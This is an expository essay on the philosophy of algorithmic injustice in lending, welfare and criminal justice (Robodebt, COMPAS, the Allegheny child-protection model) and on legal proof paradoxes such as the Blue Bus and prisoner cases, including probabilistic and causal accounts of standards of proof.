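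### What the loan officer should do

If the software classifies an applicant as high risk, a loan officer who decides how to treat the applicant on that basis alone is guilty of doxastic negligence. This means forming beliefs too early, and acting on them, when the evidence is highly uncertain. She can be negligent even if her decision happens to be right.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want her to consider whether there are options besides approval and refusal, such as a different rate or a referral to social services. They also want her to consider whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than another with the same score, and whether her own biases could be affecting her judgment. They think that if she is reasonably certain that injustice makes one applicant relevantly different from another, she should offer the disadvantaged one a more lenient rate.

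Often she won't be certain how far injustice has affected an applicant, or she may not know how much to trust her own estimate, which philosophers call higher-order uncertainty. She should then suspend belief about the applicant, apply a general rule that gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt, and look for more information.

This resembles the duty to run a medical test that Lee-Stronach defended in *The Problem of Ignorance*, but his earlier calculation doesn't directly apply here. The test improved the doctor's chances of choosing the right drug. The loan officer may already have a good estimate of the risk and wants to know what the applicant is owed, which the article provides no scale for measuring.

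More information can also have drawbacks. The authors mention privacy, and Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) describes another problem. Child protection officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk model that counted whether parents had used the county's crisis services, which gave poor families a reason not to ask for help.

The advice leaves open how much more lenient the rate should be, who should pay for it, and how much evidence would be enough to end the suspension of belief. Since the authors think injustice may shape nearly all decisions of this kind, the temporary rule could easily become the usual one. Approval is also not always the kinder decision. A lower rate makes repayment easier, but A may lose her home if she defaults anyway.

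### Is this about procedure or outcomes?

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach insist that the lender's procedure is unjust, not only its results. The two are hard to separate. One bank may think loans should go to people who will repay them, and another may think lending should also help to repair past wrongs. The banks disagree about what lending is for, but each can treat like cases alike by its own standard.

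The political philosopher John Rawls called a procedure "pure" if its fairness is what makes the outcome fair, as with a coin toss. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) draws on this idea and proposes separating the objectionable parts of the data-generating process from the rest. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach in effect reply that algorithmic decisions often differ from coin tosses, because the fairness of these decisions depends partly on whether the results reduce injustice. They even allow an officer to treat unlike cases alike if that would bring society closer to justice.

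They count the officer's deliberation as part of the procedure, but admit that a sceptic could accept all their practical advice without calling it that. They seem right to concede this. The label matters mainly when an officer approves a deserving applicant without thinking. In that case, they hold that the officer has failed in a duty, even though the applicant has no complaint about the outcome.

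A more serious challenge is about who may impose this standard on others. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* discusses an almost identical bank, whose accurate algorithm approves fewer loans for a minority because of discrimination in education, housing and work. The paper argues that anyone who calls such an algorithm biased, in a law or a campaign, is making a moral demand, and that people may make such demands only if nobody could reasonably reject them. Egalitarians might object to the bank's policy, but libertarians might not, and according to some theories of structural injustice, many individually innocent acts can produce an unjust result.

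This doesn't apply to a bank that adopts Wide Procedural Justice voluntarily, since the paper exempts companies' decisions about their own algorithms. It does make the standard harder to defend as a legal requirement. But the test favours existing arrangements, because it selects the least demanding reasonable theory whenever reasonable people disagree. Anyone who thinks those arrangements are unjust therefore has grounds to reject the test.

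### Would people do better?

People often predict worse than simple formulas. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts a 1943 study in which Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college freshmen. A formula that used only their high school rank and aptitude test score did slightly better than counsellors who also had interviews and personality tests. The counsellors gave the rank and test score more weight than the students' results justified.

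Such studies do not refute Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, who claim that people can judge which differences between applicants matter morally, not that people are better at predicting defaults. But they offer no evidence that loan officers make such moral judgments well, and the evidence from bail hearings is discouraging. In a 2019 study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Albright found that judges overrode risk-score recommendations to impose cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

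The authors assume that decision-makers are more likely to have biases that favour existing injustice than biases that oppose it. They use this to argue against hasty decisions, but biased people can also deliberate slowly. Their best defence is the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, which would let officers depart from the software only in an applicant's favour. This rule would have prevented the extra cash bail, but officers could find more excuses for white applicants than for Black ones, so the bank would still have to check the pattern of exceptions.

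They also assumed that only people could do this kind of moral deliberation, at least until trustworthy artificial general intelligence arrived, which in 2021 they thought was far off. Language models can now generate detailed discussions of why a mother has gaps in her employment and whether those gaps should count against her. That doesn't make the models trustworthy, but it does mean that the assumption now has to be argued for.

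*Supervising Automated Decisions* goes further and rejects human review as a remedy for a bad tool. Its main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison partly on the basis of COMPAS scores. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that judges could disagree with the scores. The chapter calls this a poor compromise because overriding a tool will tend to make decisions worse if the tool predicts better than people and spreads its errors no less fairly, and nobody should use a tool that fails either test.

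For predictions about a person's own conduct, the chapter adds that a tool may count only what the person has done, and only if she had a fair chance to avoid the consequences. COMPAS fails this test because it counts factors such as whether a defendant's parents separated. Under the same rule, a mortgage lender should probably ignore the couple's postcode instead of asking an officer to make up for it later. The mother's employment gaps are a harder case, because whether she had a real choice depends on the childcare available to her. Somebody has to judge that, if only when designing the software.

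Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, is more willing to rely on algorithms. He argues that a bank manager may follow an algorithm that nobody understands if it sorts applicants well enough, much as patients follow medical advice they could not work out for themselves. But he assumes that the process serves a worthwhile end. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach question whether predicting default is the right end, so accurate predictions would not resolve their doubt.

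### The cost of waiting

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer the objection that scrutiny takes time by arguing that efficiency has little value if it preserves injustice on a massive scale. They recognise that doing nothing can also preserve injustice, so they allow a loan officer to act while she is still unsure. She could approve more loans for disadvantaged groups, or treat refusals as open to revision.

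They do not estimate how much delay harms applicants, which varies with the decision. In 2006 Indiana introduced an automated system for welfare, Medicaid and food stamps. As Third Bit recounts from Virginia Eubanks's research, the system cut off hundreds of thousands of people, often over minor procedural failures that caseworkers would previously have sorted out by phone. An official there could have kept paying benefits while she checked, at modest cost if she was wrong. With a mortgage, a refusal that the bank reverses after a month is little use to an applicant who has lost the house to another buyer, and the bank can't easily take back a loan once the seller has the money.

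The kind of output also matters. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) contrasts cameras that alert police to a crime in progress with software that predicts where crime will happen. If the cameras are evenly spread, they only report an event. The forecasts may rest on crime data shaped by injustice, and minority residents are more likely to suffer the unnecessary stops that follow. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could use a distinction like this to vary how much caution they demand.

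### Finding the fault in the system

The 2021 article focuses on the person who receives a prediction. In *Liberalism and Automated Injustice*, a 2024 handbook chapter, Lee-Stronach considers where else in an institution's decision an injustice might arise. He adapts David Marr's framework for explaining human vision, which separates the problem a system solves from the method it uses and the machinery that carries out that method.

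Lee-Stronach distinguishes six points at which an algorithmic decision can go wrong. An institution may decide about something that is none of its business, as when an employer uses software to predict applicants' sexual orientation. It may set the wrong goal. Its data may represent people badly, as when developers train face recognition mostly on pictures of white men. The algorithm may work worse for some people or give them no say. The hardware may fail, as when a soap dispenser's sensor does not detect darker skin. Finally, the institution may not explain its decisions to the people they affect.

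His most developed example, modelled on Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, is a welfare department that automatically demands repayment from people it believes it has overpaid. The software compares a person's average monthly income with the limit for receiving benefits. Suppose the limit is $1,500 a month, and a man earns $4,000 a month for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he claims benefits. His average is $2,000, so he gets a debt notice although he was entitled to every payment. Lee-Stronach thinks the injustice lies in the department's goal. If the department counts missed debts as errors but not false demands, its best policy is to bill everyone.

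On this analysis, the mortgage lender's fault also lies mainly in its goal, since the lender asked only who would default. The loan officer's review therefore looks like a late and partial remedy, although the 2021 article also called for better design. Lee-Stronach gives less guidance in the chapter on what the right goal would be. He calls the chapter a rough map and accepts that some injustices arise only from a system's relation to its surroundings, such as who controls it and whether people can avoid it.

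He also doubts that every institution should make predictions. A court deciding whether someone is liable may need to find the best explanation of the evidence, which is different from estimating a probability.

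## Can statistics alone prove a case against someone?

Courts rarely know for certain what happened, so they need a standard of proof, which sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before they may accept it. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The difference can affect the outcome. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, but the victim's family later won a civil suit against him.

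Legal probabilists hold that each standard of proof is a minimum probability that the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) puts the typical minimum above 50% for ordinary civil claims, at about 75–80% for more serious ones such as committing someone to hospital, and above 95% for crimes. Decision theory offers a way to set the figure. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting does less expected harm only when guilt is more than 90% likely. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the figure is 50%. Courts would use these thresholds to decide when to accept a claim, while Lee-Stronach's earlier thresholds were for officials deciding which small risks to ignore.

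### Buses and prisoners

Two imaginary cases challenge this view. In the first, a bus driver negligently injures a pedestrian, and nobody can tell which company owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses on the route. If that makes it 65% likely that the bus was theirs, the pedestrian seems to have met the civil standard. In the second, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan, but no evidence shows who he was. Any prisoner the prosecutor picks is 99% likely to be guilty.

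Many people would nevertheless refuse to hold the company liable or convict the prisoner. The risk of error can't be their only objection, because courts readily accept an eyewitness who recognises a Blue Bus and is right about 70% of the time, as Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. It seems unfair for the company to lose because of its size, or the prisoner to be convicted because of where he was, when the court has learned nothing about what either of them did. Blue Bus would also lose every case of this kind, even when its competitor caused the accident.

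Courts treat statistical evidence less consistently than the puzzles suggest. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, notes that they accept some statistical evidence of causation, especially in toxic-substance suits, but reject other kinds. The legal scholars Allen and Smiciklas argue that US law has no general aversion to statistical proof and that even bare statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable enough. If they are right, philosophers need to explain when statistics are enough, rather than why they never are.

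### Thomson and the missing cause

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) discusses a case in which a taxi forces a driver, Mrs Smith, into a parked car. Mrs Smith could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten taxis in town that night. Thomson thinks this evidence against Red Cab lacks a causal connection with the claim that one of its taxis was responsible.

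A witness who thought the taxi looked red would supply a connection, because if the taxi was red, that would explain why it looked red to him. So would news that Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening that ended in a drunken brawl, since the party could explain the accident. Another example would be a report that a red taxi hit another parked car four blocks further on and that its driver seemed drunk, since his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with this accident.

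Thomson accepts that statistics can be individualised evidence, her term for evidence with the right causal connection. Suppose a rejected job applicant alleges discrimination and shows that the racial make-up of the employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population. Thomson counts these figures as individualised evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

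Thomson compares a jury with a man called Alfred to explain why courts should care. His friend Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so Alfred is right to think it 95% likely that Bert will lose. But he doesn't know that Bert will lose, and if he says so and is right, he is just lucky. A jury that relied on Red Cab's share of the taxis and reached the right verdict would be lucky in the same way. Thomson sympathises with the view that a just verdict needs something that guarantees its truth, as the taxi's colour would if it caused what the witness saw. Jurors need not be certain that they have such a guarantee, and in a civil case they need only think it more likely than not.

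Thomson agrees, however, that Red Cab is 60% likely to be responsible. She thinks individualised evidence matters for some reason other than raising that probability.

### Putting causes into the probability

In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) defends the view that standards of proof reduce to probability thresholds, but he argues that deriving the right probability takes more than statistics. He combines Thomson's analysis with formal causal inference, the field that supplies tools like the causal diagram in the mortgage example. The article appeared online in December 2023 and in print in the journal *Noûs* a year later. This account rests on its published abstract, Thomson's paper and other philosophers' discussions of the same puzzles. The next calculation is an illustration and does not come from the article.

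A company's share of the buses equals its expected share of the accidents only if both companies' buses cause accidents at the same rate. Suppose the competitor's buses, which make up 35% of the total, cause accidents at three times the rate of Blue Bus's. Multiplying each share by its relative rate gives 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for Blue Bus and 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for the competitor. The probability that Blue Bus is responsible is then 0.65/(0.65 + 1.05), or about 38%, so the claim against it should fail under the probabilist's own 50% threshold.

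Testimony needs the same care. If Blue Bus ran only 20% of the buses and both fleets were equally safe, there would be only about a 37% chance that the bus was blue, even if a witness who is right 70% of the time said it was.

*Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* shows how much the answer depends on what caused the crash. Its version has 80 blue buses and 20 red ones. If every bus is equally likely to crash, the probability that a blue one did is 80%. If one company's chief executive staged the crash as a murder, the sizes of the fleets are irrelevant and the probability is 50%. Similarly, someone who owns 80 pens is no more likely to have scribbled in a library book than someone who owns 20. If exactly one company has a careless policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing, and only one bus crashes, the probability that Blue Bus is responsible falls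 to 16%, because it would average four crashes under that policy.

But in the original puzzle the court knows nothing about accident rates, and ignorance alone doesn't lower the probability that Blue Bus is responsible. Suppose one company's buses are three times as dangerous as the other's, and the court thinks either company is equally likely to be the more dangerous one. Blue Bus's weight is then 0.65 × (1 + 3) = 2.6 and its competitor's is 0.35 × (3 + 1) = 1.4, so the probability is still 65%. To reject the claim, a causal account needs a further rule that courts may not fill gaps in their causal knowledge by treating the companies alike.

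*Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023) suggests one reason for such a rule. Cases that rest on statistics alone are especially open to challenge because of uncertainty about the underlying model. On this view, these cases differ from others only in degree.

Christian Ennsgraber (2026), in *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics*, proposes a stricter test. He thinks the puzzle is about prior probabilities, which a court starts from before considering the particular evidence. A court should use a frequency as a prior only if it reflects a stable causal disposition, one that would persist if circumstances were slightly different. A witness's reliability passes, as does the probability that a random person's DNA would match a sample. A bus company's share of a route fails because it is an accidental fact with no connection to the negligent driving.

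A bus timetable may be no less stable than a witness's eyesight, so the missing connection to negligence seems to matter more. Accident records could supply that connection. If they showed that both companies' buses cause accidents equally often, the 65% figure would rest on causal information about both fleets. Many people would still hesitate, since nothing about this accident points to Blue Bus. Thomson would probably share their doubts, so a causal account that used only accident rates would not answer her main worry.

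### Does proof require knowledge?

The philosopher Sarah Moss also gives probability a central role, but she requires jurors to have knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a civil juror must be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that this confidence must amount to knowledge. To convict, a juror must know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or know that he is guilty.

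In the bus case, her view and a causal account could lead to the same verdict for similar reasons. Jurors who can't rule out that the competitor's buses are far more dangerous arguably don't know that Blue Bus is probably responsible. The two views differ more clearly in the prisoner case. If a conviction requires outright knowledge of guilt, the court must acquit all the prisoners, because jurors know only that each man is very likely to be guilty. Someone who reduces the criminal standard to a probability can't give that answer.

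Critics of knowledge requirements usually complain that they could make courts less accurate. Martin Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, adapts a thought experiment from Enoch and colleagues in which you choose a justice system for your children to live under. One system requires knowledge, and the other convicts more of the guilty without convicting a larger proportion of innocent people. Choosing the first would be strange. A causal account can answer this complaint more easily, because a court that correctly allows for accident rates should make fewer mistakes.

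### One honest customer among 99 thieves

Smith himself thinks there are limits to how courts may pursue accuracy. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Joe is one of the 100, so he is 99% likely to be a thief. If the court convicts him on that basis, it must also convict the other 99, since the evidence against them is the same and choosing among them would be arbitrary. It would then knowingly convict an innocent person, so Smith concludes that it may not convict Joe. He compares convicting all 100 to framing an innocent man to restore public order, which is close to the act Anscombe ruled out absolutely.

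A probabilist can reply that any working justice system punishes some innocent people, as Huemer pointed out, and that few would shut the courts for that reason. Smith answers that accepting a risk of mistakes is different from deliberately convicting someone innocent, even if the court doesn't know which person it is. This is a serious problem for Lee-Stronach, whose own work on absolute constraints deals with risks that are acceptable one at a time but not together.

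Better causal information would not obviously help. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* accepts that the prisoner case remains a problem even if the bus case does not, because each prisoner really is very likely to be guilty. Lee-Stronach denies that probability thresholds permit verdicts on statistics alone, so he needs to explain why 99% is the wrong probability to use in the prisoner case.

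Lee-Stronach might argue that the evidence against a prisoner seems to be the same whether or not he took part. Some probabilists similarly say that evidence has no weight if it would be equally likely whether the defendant were guilty or innocent. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman disputes that the evidence is equally likely either way in cases like this. Even if it is, requiring a minimum ratio between those two likelihoods is different from requiring a minimum probability of guilt, so relying on that ratio would give up the reduction that Lee-Stronach defends.

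Smith's objection would also apply if probabilities were derived in a purely causal way. Suppose a reliable guard had separately identified each of the 100 people as a thief, and the till had recorded one sale. The court would have causally connected evidence against everyone, but it would still know that one of them was innocent.

### When the victim would get nothing

Lewis Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that civil courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone, because refusing can be unjust to the victim. He discusses British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers negligently exposed them to the dust. The workers could not prove which employer's dust had caused the disease. In a line of cases that began with *Fairchild* in 2002, the courts let them recover damages from any employer that had materially increased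 the risk.

The American case *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that caused cancer in the patients' daughters. Decades later, the daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court made the manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares. A causal account could accept this result. The companies all sold the same compound, so if their pills were equally dangerous, market share was a good guide to each company's share of the harm.

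Ross would extend the approach to the bus case, even though only one company there was negligent. If the damages were £100,000, Blue Bus would pay £65,000 and its competitor £35,000. The innocent company would then lose at most £65,000, whereas the victim would bear the full £100,000 loss if the claim were dismissed. In a single case, though, the innocent company would lose less on average if Blue Bus paid everything (£35,000) than if the companies split the damages (£45,500). The argument for splitting is therefore strongest when such accidents recur, because each company then pays for roughly the harm it causes.

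Ross answers the objection that one company did nothing wrong by arguing that companies with similar safety standards expose pedestrians to similar risks for each bus they run. A company with better standards may prove it and avoid the inference from its market share. He adds that companies could fit their buses with trackers, so they are partly responsible for the missing evidence.

Ross therefore agrees that accident rates matter, but he expects the companies to produce them. If the pedestrian had to produce them, a company could protect itself by keeping no records. But if the burden is on the companies and they can't meet it, the court is left to decide the case on market share alone. Lee-Stronach's thesis is about how to derive the right probability. A court that accepted it would still have to decide which side should lose when the causal information is missing.
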